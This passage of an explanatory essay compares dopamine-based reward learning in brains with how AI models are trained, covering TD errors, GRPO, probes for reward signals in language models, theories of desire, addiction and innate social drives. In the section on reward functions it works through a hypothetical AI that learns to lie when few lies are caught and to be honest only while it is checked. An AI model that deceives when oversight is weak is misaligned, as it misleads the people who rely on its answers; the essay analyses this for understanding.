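| GLM-5 | GRPO for reasoning, a group average for agent tasks, then distillation | No |
| DeepSeek-V4 | GRPO for specialists, then distillation | No |
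| GLM-5.2 | Reinforcement learning with a critic for agent tasks | Yes |

The entry for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, relies on *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), which analyses the model's training objective. For agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, *GLM-5* describes a method that subtracts the group's mean score but does not divide by the standard deviation. That method would give the four answers in the earlier example values of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Distillation is also spreading. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 among the other models that use a form of it.

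Z.ai went back to using a critic for GLM-5.2 because its tasks were long. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the team had to divide long attempts into pieces, which made it hard to average whole attempts. Hou and colleagues, whose method helped train GLM-5.2, add that training on a group of attempts has to wait for the slowest one. With a critic, the program can learn from each attempt as soon as it ends. They tested the method on a smaller model using SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved 23.0% of them before this training, 27.0% after training with an improved version of GRPO and 29.8% after training with the critic. If tasks keep getting longer, more developers may return to TD errors.

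OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say that they use reinforcement learning, but they do not disclose the full training rules for their current models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models learn from TD errors, group averages or something else. The claim that today's AI systems share the brain's TD learning does not hold for several leading open-weight models and is a guess for the leading closed ones. The weaker claim that they learn from some kind of reward prediction error has much better support.

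### Signs of prediction errors inside language models

A model can also compute something like a TD error while it runs, even if its training never used one. Demircan and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, play a simple text game in which it chose left or right twice and got a reward that depended on both choices. The model often found the best choices by trial and error. Its connections did not change during the game, so it adapted only through the growing record of past choices and rewards in its text.

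The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of a Q-learning program that they had fitted to Llama's choices. When they switched this feature off, Llama earned less reward and behaved less like a Q-learner. They describe Llama as trained only to predict the next token. A model that predicts text about people playing games would presumably do better if it tracked whether results were better or worse than expected, so pretraining could produce such features without any reward.

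Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals while models solved problems, mostly in mathematics. They used TD errors to train a probe, a small separate network that reads the activity in one layer of a language model and predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. This training did not change the language model. They then removed the probe's least important inputs and found that less than 1% of the units in a layer were enough for the prediction. They called these units value neurons, although each is just one number in the layer's activity.

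Before a model began its answer, the probe predicted only moderately well whether the answer would be correct. Given one question the model would answer correctly and one it would not, the probe ranked them in the right order about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Guessing would give 50%, and question length alone gave 62%. For the smallest model, question length did better than the probe. By the end of an answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

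Setting the top 1% of these units in one early layer to zero cut a model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%. When randomly chosen units were set to zero instead, accuracy was 77.0%. Zeroing the top units had little effect on tests of factual recall, which suggests that they matter specifically for reasoning. But the model might need them for some part of reasoning other than estimating reward. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They note that the chosen units may overlap with units with unusually large activity, and that a probe trained on different answers might select different units.

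To look for prediction errors, the team divided each answer into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the answer several times and used the share of correct results as the value estimate. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 after it, the error for that paragraph is about 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5. A second probe learned to predict these errors from the model's activity, and again a few units were enough, which the team called dopamine neurons. In their examples, one peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

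The match was weaker than the examples suggest. Although the team kept only paragraphs with errors larger than 0.3 in either direction, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged only 0.28 across the layers of one model. The best layers were still useful. When the probe chose among four possible next paragraphs at each point, accuracy on the mathematics test averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice.

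Xu and colleagues also compared a pretrained model with two versions of it that had gone through reinforcement learning. About 28% of the units in the top 1% for either the original or one of the later versions were in the top 1% for both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. At least some of these units therefore tracked likely success before reinforcement learning began.

Finding a prediction error inside a model does not show that such an error trained it. An error trains a network only if it determines how the network's connections change. In GRPO, the training program calculates the advantages from the scores alone, regardless of what the model's units appear to predict. Conversely, a network can learn from TD errors without representing them. The program that trained the deep Q-network calculated each error from the network's outputs, so the network did not need a unit to represent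 it.

The firing of dopamine neurons follows the error, and Steinberg's experiment showed that it can also drive learning. Xu and colleagues changed a model's activity and its answers changed, but they did not test whether these units affect what a model learns. They say their comparison with neuroscience concerns only what the units appear to compute and does not establish a biological match.

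## Does learning from prediction errors settle what an agent comes to value?

Even if we knew that brains and AI systems all run TD learning, we could not predict from that what an AI would care about, because the TD equation takes the reward as given and works the same way whatever produces it.

### The same rule with different rewards

In *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026) prove that if a learner repeatedly meets the same uncertain outcome and learns equally from good and bad surprises, its estimate converges to the expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. This requires that the rewards stay within fixed limits, that each is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed, such as 1/t on trial t. The sum of these rates, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3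 + …, grows without limit, so the learner can correct any starting estimate, but the sum of their squares is finite, so the effect of chance dies away.

None of these conditions restricts what produces the reward, which could be juice, a point in a game or another animal's pain. Similar proofs exist for TD learning over many steps, as long as the policy stays fixed and the learner keeps a separate estimate for each situation and continues to visit them all.

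The juice example shows that the rule has little influence on the direction of learning. If the juice were replaced with a bitter drink worth −1, every error and estimate would keep its size but change sign. After many trials, the delay's estimate would approach −1 and the cue's −0.9, and a policy trained on these errors would learn to avoid the cue instead of seeking it.

The reward function does not always settle the matter either. Suppose an AI system gains 0.2 whenever it tells a certain kind of lie, loses 1 if someone catches it, and gets nothing for telling the truth. If p is the chance that someone catches the lie, the expected reward for lying is:

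(1 − p) × 0.2 + p × (0.2 − 1) = 0.2 − p

If people catch half the lies, the estimate for lying settles at −0.3 and the system learns to tell the truth. If they catch one in twenty, it settles at +0.15 and the system learns to lie. The two systems have the same learning rule and reward function, and differ only in how closely people check their answers. Byrnes made a similar point when he argued that a learner would turn a rule against lying into a rule against getting caught.

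A developer might try to fix this with a penalty of 0.5 for every lie, which would make the estimate negative for any p. But the developer can only penalize detected lies, so this doesn't help with the rest.

The truthful system might keep telling the truth even if the checks stopped. With an estimate of −0.3 for lying, it would rarely lie, and so would rarely find out that nobody was checking. Its honesty would then depend on its lack of experience with unchecked lies. A system that could plan might start lying as soon as it learned from some other source that the checks had stopped.

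Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) changed the reward function but kept the learning method the same in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*. In their simulation, a tall agent can reach and digest all the fruit. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit, cannot reach the trees, and fails in 70% of its attempts to pick fruit from shrubs. The tall agent can help by picking a yellow fruit and dropping it. The researchers made helping harder for the tall agent by putting a desert between the yellow and red fruit and widening it.

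Agents whose reward function included the other agent's gains were less put off by the rising cost of helping than agents with more self-interested ones. Nothing in the learning method was specific to helping, so the difference came from the reward function. Mao and colleagues would call such an agent more moral only if it also responded sensibly to costs in morally neutral tasks, because otherwise it might just be bad at noticing costs.

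Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, draws a stronger conclusion. He imagines an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. If its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always choose actions that lead to cheese. Further learning cannot teach it to put grapes first, because the agent learns which actions are better by the standard of that reward function. Adding a second reward function to select the first would raise the same problem about the second. Sripada concludes that such an agent is not truly responsible for what it does, and that neither are people if they are built this way.

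He assumes that the reward function captures the agent's aims, which Turner denies. But both would agree that the learning rule alone does not determine those aims.

### What the learning rule does affect

An agent that learns from prediction errors comes to value things that lead to reward. In an example from Haas (2023), *The Evaluative Mind*, grinding coffee beans is not rewarding in itself, but it gets a high value estimate because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is rewarding.

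A cue with a high estimate can also train new behaviour. Suppose the monkey that has fully learned the juice task discovers a lever that switches on the cue. The cue's estimate is 0.9, so the first press produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, which makes the monkey more likely to press again, although it has had no juice. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. In the 1930s, for example, chimpanzees worked for tokens they could later exchange for fruit. If the juice never follows the lever, though, the cue's estimate falls and the monkey eventually stops pressing, because a means stays attractive to a TD learner only while it keeps leading to reward.

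This makes it hard to explain how anyone comes to care about a means for its own sake. Someone who had come to love grinding coffee would keep doing it after they gave up drinking coffee. But someone who ground coffee out of habit might keep doing it too. Psychologists have a way to tell the two apart.

In 1982 Christopher Adams published an experiment in which rats pressed a lever for sugar. He then made some of them ill after they ate sugar away from the lever, so that they no longer wanted it. When the rats returned to the lever, it produced no sugar, so they could not learn anything new about what pressing led to. Rats that no longer wanted sugar pressed much less than rats that still liked it if they had made only 100 rewarded presses before, but about as much if they had made 500.

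This procedure is known as devaluation. Purposeful actions stop when their outcome loses its appeal, while habits continue. A simple TD learner behaves like the rats with long training. Its estimate for pressing comes from all the sugar it got in the past, and no error lowers that estimate until it presses again and gets less reward than predicted. The rats with less training must have used something more, such as a memory that the lever produces sugar, combined with their new dislike of sugar. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that researchers studying devaluation have concentrated on how animals learn what causes what, and have said little about how the food itself loses its worth.

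People may form habits less easily than rats, at least in a laboratory. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce this kind of habit in people through extra training. Even so, the rats show that reward can build a lasting behaviour that no longer gets the animal anything it wants. An AI that kept behaving well in new circumstances might have good values, or it might just have a habit like the one the rats formed after 500 presses.

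The details of the learning rule can also change how an agent treats risk. A learner with a rate of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.3 for bad ones gives bad surprises three times the weight, so its estimate for an even gamble on 1 or 0 hovers around 0.25, like the most cautious estimate in the dopamine example. The gamble pays 0.5 on average, but this learner would rather have a certain 0.3. If the two rates were swapped, the estimate would hover around 0.75, and the learner would choose the gamble over a certain 0.7.

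Bellini and colleagues prove the general result. If bad surprises count 1 + β times as much as good ones, the estimate converges to the point where the expected gains above it are 1 + β times the expected shortfalls below it. In the gamble, β is 2. The economist Faruk Gul had arrived at the same quantity in 1991 in a theory of disappointment that did not refer to learning. To illustrate the theory, Bellini and colleagues describe someone choosing between running and rock climbing before knowing how busy each week will be. A short run is satisfying even in a busy week, but climbing can be thrilling in a quiet week and miserable in a busy one. Someone very sensitive to disappointment will choose running.

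In a 2004 study, people with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, learned better from bad outcomes when off their medication and better from good outcomes when on it. A drug might therefore make someone bolder without changing what they find rewarding. The brain also seems to keep many estimates of reward, some more optimistic and some more cautious, so a person's attitude to risk would also depend on how the brain combines them.

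With learning rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the AI in the earlier example would stop lying once people caught more than about one lie in 13, rather than one in five. It has the same reward function as an AI with equal rates and is only more cautious about getting caught, though someone watching it might think it was more honest.

Experience can affect moral decisions in people too. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026) report that the results of past choices influence whether people follow moral rules or weigh costs and benefits. Someone might learn this way to trust a moral rule more while caring about the same people as before.

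### Do people and animals come to want reward itself?

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a small electric current into certain parts of their brains. Olds later recorded rats pressing more than 2,000 times an hour for a whole day. In an experiment published in 1965, some rats that had one hour a day to press for either food or stimulation chose the stimulation and starved. In the early 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a patient a button that stimulated his brain in a similar way. The man pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took it away.

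This looks like wireheading, although the rats had no concept of a reward signal and came to want the current only after they had tried it. That fits Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever the learner was doing when the reward arrived. What happened next is less reassuring, because some rats starved despite their established appetite for food. Shard theory predicts that agents will resist wireheading if they can foresee how it would change them, which a rat presumably cannot do.

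One explanation for such persistence is that electrodes and drugs act directly on the prediction error. If ordinary food is worth 1, the error shrinks to zero as the animal's estimate approaches 1. But a drug might keep the error at 0.2 or above, however much the animal expects. With a learning rate of 0.5, each dose would then add at least 0.1 to the estimate, which would pass 1 and keep rising. David Redish proposed a similar model of addiction in 2004. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *In Praise of Desire*, by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, describes addiction similarly. The desire for a normal food stops growing when it is in proportion to the satisfaction the food brings, but the desire for a drug can grow without limit.

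In Redish's model, cocaine always comes as a surprise, so a cue that already predicts it should not stop a rat from learning about a second cue. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 using Kamin's blocking procedure and found that the first cue did block learning about the second. The simplest version of the model is therefore wrong, at least for cocaine. Rats also don't always prefer drugs to other rewards. In another experiment published that year, 94% of rats chose sweetened water over cocaine.

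Addiction in people involves more than habit. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites a 1985 study in which daily heroin users took about $36 worth a day and organised their working lives around paying for it, often by working in the heroin trade. Other people with addictions tamper with medical records to get prescription drugs, or go from doctor to doctor until one agrees to prescribe them. All this takes planning. Gershman suggests that addiction leaves people's ability to pursue goals largely intact but takes over their choice of goals.

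People addicted to a drug pursue the drug, perhaps for the feeling or for relief from craving. Few of them are thinking about dopamine, and many wish they did not want the drug. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes compares a reinforcement learner that plans to an agent with desires, accompanied by a little demon that alters those desires. An agent that knew about the demon might try to keep it away, as people do when they refuse to try heroin. The agent might also cooperate if the demon offered something that appealed to its existing desires. The comparison helps to explain why people differ, but it doesn't predict what a particular agent would do.

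The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine will starve unless someone feeds them, yet when they taste something sweet, they still make the facial movements that rats make when they enjoy food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) treats this as evidence that the dopamine system is one cause of pleasure and not pleasure itself. People with an addiction, by contrast, can desperately want a drug that they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy.

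Wanting can change without new learning. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge squirted extremely salty water into rats' mouths each time a metal lever appeared, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted the salt while craving it. An estimate of the lever's value learned from past rewards would still have been negative.

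According to Juechems and Summerfield, Berridge's theory explains such results by proposing that the body's current needs raise or lower learned value. A hungrier animal immediately approaches food faster, whatever its earlier training.

Whether people want reward itself is several separate questions. Someone who wants pleasure doesn't necessarily want a prediction error, and someone with an addiction may want neither. We can tell from an AI's training code that a prediction error changed the network, but not that the network has anything like wanting or liking, since even in rats those can be separated from each other and from what the animal has learned.

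### Is desire a form of reward learning?

Schroeder and Arpaly's theory of desire may be the strongest link between reward learning and values. They think that to desire something is to treat it as a reward. Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that they mean desires for things wanted for their own sake, and that they count something as a reward if it triggers reinforcement learning.

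One of their examples is Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. He steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, Juan desires the smile, or more likely the approval it expresses. He still has this desire when asleep, because his brain is still organised so that noticing approval would produce the signal.

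Schroeder reached this view by asking what in the brain causes the things people associate with desire. Someone who wants tea tends to make tea, enjoys the thought of it, and notices a tin of it on a shelf. Schroeder argues that the dopamine system is the common cause of these effects and that it produces learning. He therefore identifies desire with this kind of learning, much as chemists identified water with H₂O. The theory also handles a case that is a problem for the more popular view that a desire is a tendency to act. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, but doesn't enjoy it and can't give a reason for it. The man has a tendency to turn on radios, but he doesn't seem to want them on.

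If Schroeder and Arpaly are right, any system that uses its representation of something to drive reward learning has a desire for that thing. We could then infer from how a system learns that it has desires, but to find out what it desires, we would still have to know what it treats as a reward.

It is also unclear how the theory applies to language models. In GRPO, a separate program scores the model's answers and calculates the advantages, so the model's own idea of a good answer need not play any part in producing the learning signal. Once developers stop training a model, nothing it represents can drive reward learning. The theory therefore seems to imply that the finished model has no desires, even if it persistently pursues some outcome.

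The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection. On this theory, a creature could want sunny days without being pleased by sunshine, sad about clouds, or moved to do anything about the weather. It would only need to represent sunny days and learn from them in the right way. Defenders can answer that science sometimes shows that a familiar thing lacks features everyone associated with it. But desires in this sense are of limited use for predicting behaviour, because an AI might have many of them without acting on any.

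Pober accepts that desires belong to the reward system but thinks Schroeder and Arpaly place them in the wrong part of it. In his examples, Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, tries them out of politeness, and loves them. Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps a kind of chocolate bar he remembers adoring as a child, but he finds it far too sweet. Because the frog legs turn out to be rewarding and the chocolate does not, Schroeder and Arpaly's theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer did not want the chocolate. Schroeder and Arpaly can reply that Marge wanted a certain taste and didn't know that frog legs had it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate and that Marge acquired a new desire.

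Pober's main argument is that a desire has to come before the action it explains, whereas the reward comes afterwards. Only the expectation of reward comes early enough, so he identifies desires with states of the part of the system that predicts reward. On this view, something can have a high value estimate without being desired. For Pober, a monkey that responds to a light because it signals juice desires the juice, and the light only activates that desire.

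Schroeder and Arpaly had rejected this option because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober doubts that this rules out a state that is both a prediction and a desire. The choice between the two theories matters for AI. A system trained with a critic explicitly predicts reward, but the critic is often a separate network that the policy can run without. On Pober's theory, it would be odd if the desires belonged to the critic, since it doesn't choose actions.

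The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that every desire comes from reward learning. People with Parkinson's disease lose some motivation, but this might only show that the brain needs dopamine to act on a desire, wherever the desire came from. Some desires could come from judgements about what would be best, regardless of how rewarding it would be. The reviewer thinks this might explain why people can use self-control to resist some desires in favour of others.

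Most people would think badly of a parent who left small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine, but worse of one who did it to watch football. If addiction is simply a very strong desire, it is hard to see why it should be any excuse. Schroeder and Arpaly answer that addicts act partly from habit, and that disappointed expectations give them cravings out of proportion to what they desire. The reviewer replies that we would expect a strong desire to produce cravings. On Pober's theory, the addict's exaggerated expectations are part of the desire itself, so they can't provide a separate excuse.

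Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, distinguishes people's various desires and preferences from the reward functions they also have if they learn by reinforcement. A dieter, for example, can sincerely want to eat less cake and still find it rewarding. Someone who wanted an AI to learn human values would have to decide which of these it should learn.

### Can prediction errors choose an agent's goals?

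In every case so far, the reward function has come from outside the learning process. Some researchers think people partly make their own. Juechems and Summerfield suggest people learn targets for things like financial security, health or moral worth, in addition to the body's targets for food and water. On this view, reward is whatever brings a person closer to a target. Someone who has $4,000 and wants savings of $10,000 would find another $1,000 rewarding, but might find it much less rewarding after reaching the target.

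Sripada allows for something similar. A child who enjoys time with their father and displays of athletic skill may become attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and then find the team's victories rewarding in themselves. But Sripada still thinks that which attachments can form depends on something prior to learning, in this case the child's enjoyment of company and athleticism.

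Haas argues that evaluation shapes much more than decisions about what to do. When an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, people see the two alternately, and they are more likely to see a picture they associate with reward. Reward has similar effects on attention and memory. She concludes that the mind constantly rates things as better or worse and uses these ratings to select what to see, remember and do. She limits this claim to much of the mind, not all of it, and takes no position on where the rewards come from.

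In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, Haas applies these ideas to machines, using a simple simulated world in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fairness. If people learn fairness by a similar process, such worlds could be a good place to study it. But a designer who makes fairness rewarding has already decided what the agent should care about.

Gershman's proposal gives prediction errors a larger role. He considers an agent that sets its own goals, such as reaching a certain place, and gets a reward of 1 when it succeeds. TD learning can teach it to reach any goal it sets. To choose between goals, the agent looks for the largest expected prediction error, which is the total of all the errors it can expect on the way, with later ones discounted. Gershman shows that this total has a simple form:

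expected prediction error = expected reward − current estimate

The later estimates cancel out, as they did in PPO with λ at 1. The calculation assumes that the estimates change slowly enough to be treated as fixed.

For a pianist choosing what to practise, the last column gives a quarter of the weight to expected reward and the rest to expected prediction error. Gershman also considers a mixture of the two because people sometimes return to things they already do well.

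| Piece | Expected reward | Current estimate | Expected prediction error | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Far too hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pianist chooses a piece within reach, learns it, and moves on as the expected reward catches up with the actual reward. An agent that sought only reward would keep playing the piece it had mastered. Gershman adds that an agent seeking positive prediction errors would have little to gain from fooling itself. If it declared every situation rewarding, it would soon come to expect the reward, and the errors would vanish. An electrode that directly raised the error would be more of a threat, because the agent's expectations would never catch up.

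Several findings fit the proposal. In a gambling task, people's reported happiness rose and fell with their recent prediction errors. In another experiment, children aged four and five saw pencils stuck to a wall, some within easy reach and some that they had to jump for. Most took an easy one when an adult asked them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump when the adult invited them to play a game of getting a pencil.

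In a 1974 study, pigeons could choose an option that always gave food or one that gave food half the time. They preferred the second, but only if a coloured light signalled in advance whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that the wait between the light and the food makes pigeons underestimate the reward, so the light that signals food comes as a pleasant surprise. He has to assume this underestimate, and other theories also explain why animals like informative cues. He leaves open whether his theory can predict which goals people choose, and whether dopamine plays any part in that choice.

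Even if the theory is right, it explains some kinds of caring better than others. It fits hobbies and record-setting, as with the man Gershman mentions who visited 46,495 pubs. It fits friendship less well, because people do not usually lose interest in their friends once they know what to expect from them. It also doesn't favour good goals over bad ones. Someone who was equally underconfident about playing the violin and forging signatures could get the same pleasant surprises from practising either.

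## How do inborn human drives compare with the rewards given to AI?

A learner's aims depend on its reward function, as the example of reversing AlphaZero's rewards showed. So to predict an AI's values from a person's, we have to compare what genes make rewarding for people with what developers make rewarding for AI.

### Where human rewards come from

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The larger one, which includes the cortex and the striatum, learns during life. The other consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature, and the brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. Byrnes thinks genes specify most of this second system, including the circuits that produce reward. An essay in the magazine Asterisk compares the second system to a teacher that shares a brain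 with the learner.

Innate drives reward things that usually help an animal survive and reproduce, such as food, warmth, play and company. Rewarding survival or reproduction directly would not work, because those results come too late for the animal to learn from them. The drives differ between species. For example, a beaver might find it rewarding to pick up sticks, while human babies pay close attention to faces and voices.

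Some evidence supports this division. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in a mouse's brain are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if these areas contain many specialised circuits while the cortex relies mainly on a general way of learning, though counting cell types does not show what the cells do. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found more direct evidence by identifying hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant for mice and drive them to seek company.

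Reward can also depend on something an animal has learned. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came closer to the remembered song or further from it. These error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate instead of practising. Asterisk presents such findings as support for Byrnes's theory, but adds that nobody has come close to validating the theory's details.

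### Rewards that depend on need

Bread is more rewarding to a hungry person than to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a reward function. The body has a set point, or ideal level, for each thing it regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature. Drive, D, measures how far the body is from its set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces it:

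reward = D(before) − D(after)

The formula for drive raises each deviation to the power n, adds the results and takes the mth root. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the deviation. The table gives the reward from a portion of food that supplies 2 units of energy.

| Units short before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 16 |
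| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same portion of food is very rewarding to someone who is starving and unpleasant to someone who is full. Its reward also depends on other needs. If a person is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water, the drive is √(3⁴ + 4⁴), or about 18.4. Eating 2 units of food lowers it to √(1⁴ + 4⁴), or about 16.0, so the reward is about 2.3, compared with 8 if the person weren't thirsty.

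Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of its drive over time. The proof requires discounting. Suppose an animal's drive is 25. It could go straight to its set point, for a reward of 25, or first let its drive rise to 100 and then return, for rewards of −75 and 100. The rewards on both routes add up to 25, so an animal that did not discount would not prefer either, even if the second nearly killed it. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the second route is worth only −75 + 0.9 × 100 = 15.

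The theory also explains how animals prepare for a need that has not arisen. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly gave animals a cue followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had apparently learned to warm themselves in advance, which is rewarding in this model because it keeps them closer to the set point.

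*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the same idea to dopamine responses that change with an animal's need for salt. This may help explain why Robinson and Berridge's rats ran to a lever they had learned to avoid as soon as they craved salt.

A person has to judge food before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses the taste and texture of a mouthful to estimate how much it will reduce drive, and that people overeat very tasty food because this estimate is too high. So even hunger, one of the simplest human drives, relies on a proxy for what the body needs.

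Developers can write rewards that depend on an agent's needs. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses such rewards for simulated agents that have to feed themselves. But the usual rewards for language models do not depend on need. A model that has solved a thousand equations gets the same reward for solving the next one, although its prediction error may be smaller.

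### Can genes make someone care about an idea?

The body has sensors for hunger and cold, but not for friendship or justice. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner compares the genes to a developer who wants an AI to care about trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can know beforehand which of the AI's connections will represent it. Similarly, genes cannot wire a fear circuit to the thought of death, because each person learns the concept and the brain does not store it in a predictable place.

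Turner accepts that genes could connect a circuit to cells in the retina and have it produce reward when it detects a cute face, because the eye is always in the same place. But he doubts that genes could build a circuit that responds when someone thinks about cheating on a partner or realises that a friend has higher status. He concludes, as he and Pope did in shard theory, that the innate part of the reward function is fairly simple and that learning accounts for the rest.

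Turner doubts that each concept forms in a similar enough place in everyone's brain for genes to target it, because the brains of people born blind develop very differently. If caring about others depended on a circuit that checked the usual location, people born blind would not care about others, but they do. He put the chance that genes can detect several such thoughts at less than 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

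Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that genes can shape a brain without access to the finished product. Natural selection keeps whichever variants work, which is how it produced the spine and the retina. Pope and Turner replied that they had not denied this, but had claimed that a fixed circuit has only limited ways of connecting to a concept the brain learns later. Their reply is fair because a spine develops in much the same way in everyone, while concepts vary with experience.

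A better objection is that genes may be able to pick out a learned concept without specifying where in the brain it is stored. A simple innate detector could identify the right learned circuit early on, and that circuit could then take over. Imprinting seems to work like this. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and then learns what she looks like. If it sees a person first, it follows the person. Turner's argument therefore limits how genes can attach rewards to learned concepts, but it does not settle how many such rewards there are.

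### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes agrees that genes cannot encode where a concept will form. He proposes a way around this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), using the example of spiders. A circuit in the brainstem reacts to small, skittering shapes. Another circuit receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict this reaction. After a few encounters with spiders, the predictor also responds to a web, or to someone saying the word "spider", and its output alone can trigger the reaction. Genes only need to specify the brainstem detector and how the predictor learns.

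In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why it isn't enough for the brain to punish someone for seeing a spider. They would soon learn to end the punishment by closing their eyes. To teach them that a hidden spider is also bad, the punishment has to continue when they know the spider is there but can't see it, which means the reward function has to respond to thoughts as well as events.

He thinks that something similar lets people respond to each other's feelings. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking trigger a signal that roughly indicates that one is thinking about another person. The brain then briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment probably belongs to the other person, so the reward circuits can treat it as theirs. The effect depends on whether one sees that person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether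 that person is thinking about oneself.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good | Approval Reward: it feels good when they are pleased with you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: it feels good to upset them |

Sympathy Reward makes people want their friends to be happy. It also makes a friend's suffering unpleasant to watch, and looking away relieves that unpleasantness as surely as helping does. Deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter relieves it too. Sympathy Reward alone would even motivate someone to secretly put an antidepressant in an unhappy friend's drink.

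Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward usually prevents this, because people would be ashamed to do it. In *Social drives 2* (2025), he traces much of human life to this drive, including pride, the pursuit of status and the urge to follow norms. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of people in their forties. Even imagining someone's admiration brings a small reward, and Byrnes would not be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day. He also attributes flattery, lying to please people, taking credit and avoiding blame to the drive.

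Nobody has confirmed that these circuits exist. Byrnes calls his account of them speculative and says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the groups of neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies.

People can also come to care about someone through ordinary reward. USC Dornsife describes a study in *Psychological Science* in which a person's happiness became linked with rewards for the participants, who then began to care more about that person and continued to do so after the rewards stopped. This resembles Pope and Turner's story about friendship. However, the participants presumably already had whatever social drives people are born with, so the study cannot show that a learner without those drives would respond the same way. Byrnes could say that the rewards only made the stranger feel like a friend, and that Sympathy Reward then made the participants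 care more.

Social rewards may be partly learned. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) explores the role of conditioned reinforcement and social learning. If these matter, a person's reward function changes with their upbringing, and a list of innate drives could not fully describe it.

### What heritability shows

Miller's main objection to shard theory comes from studies of twins and adopted children. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that comes from genetic differences. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which average heritability across thousands of traits was 49%, and a review that found a figure of about 40% for political values. He argues that traits could not be this heritable if everyone started with the same few crude rewards and learned everything else. He adds that the heritability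 of many traits rises with age, whereas he would expect learning to make it fall.

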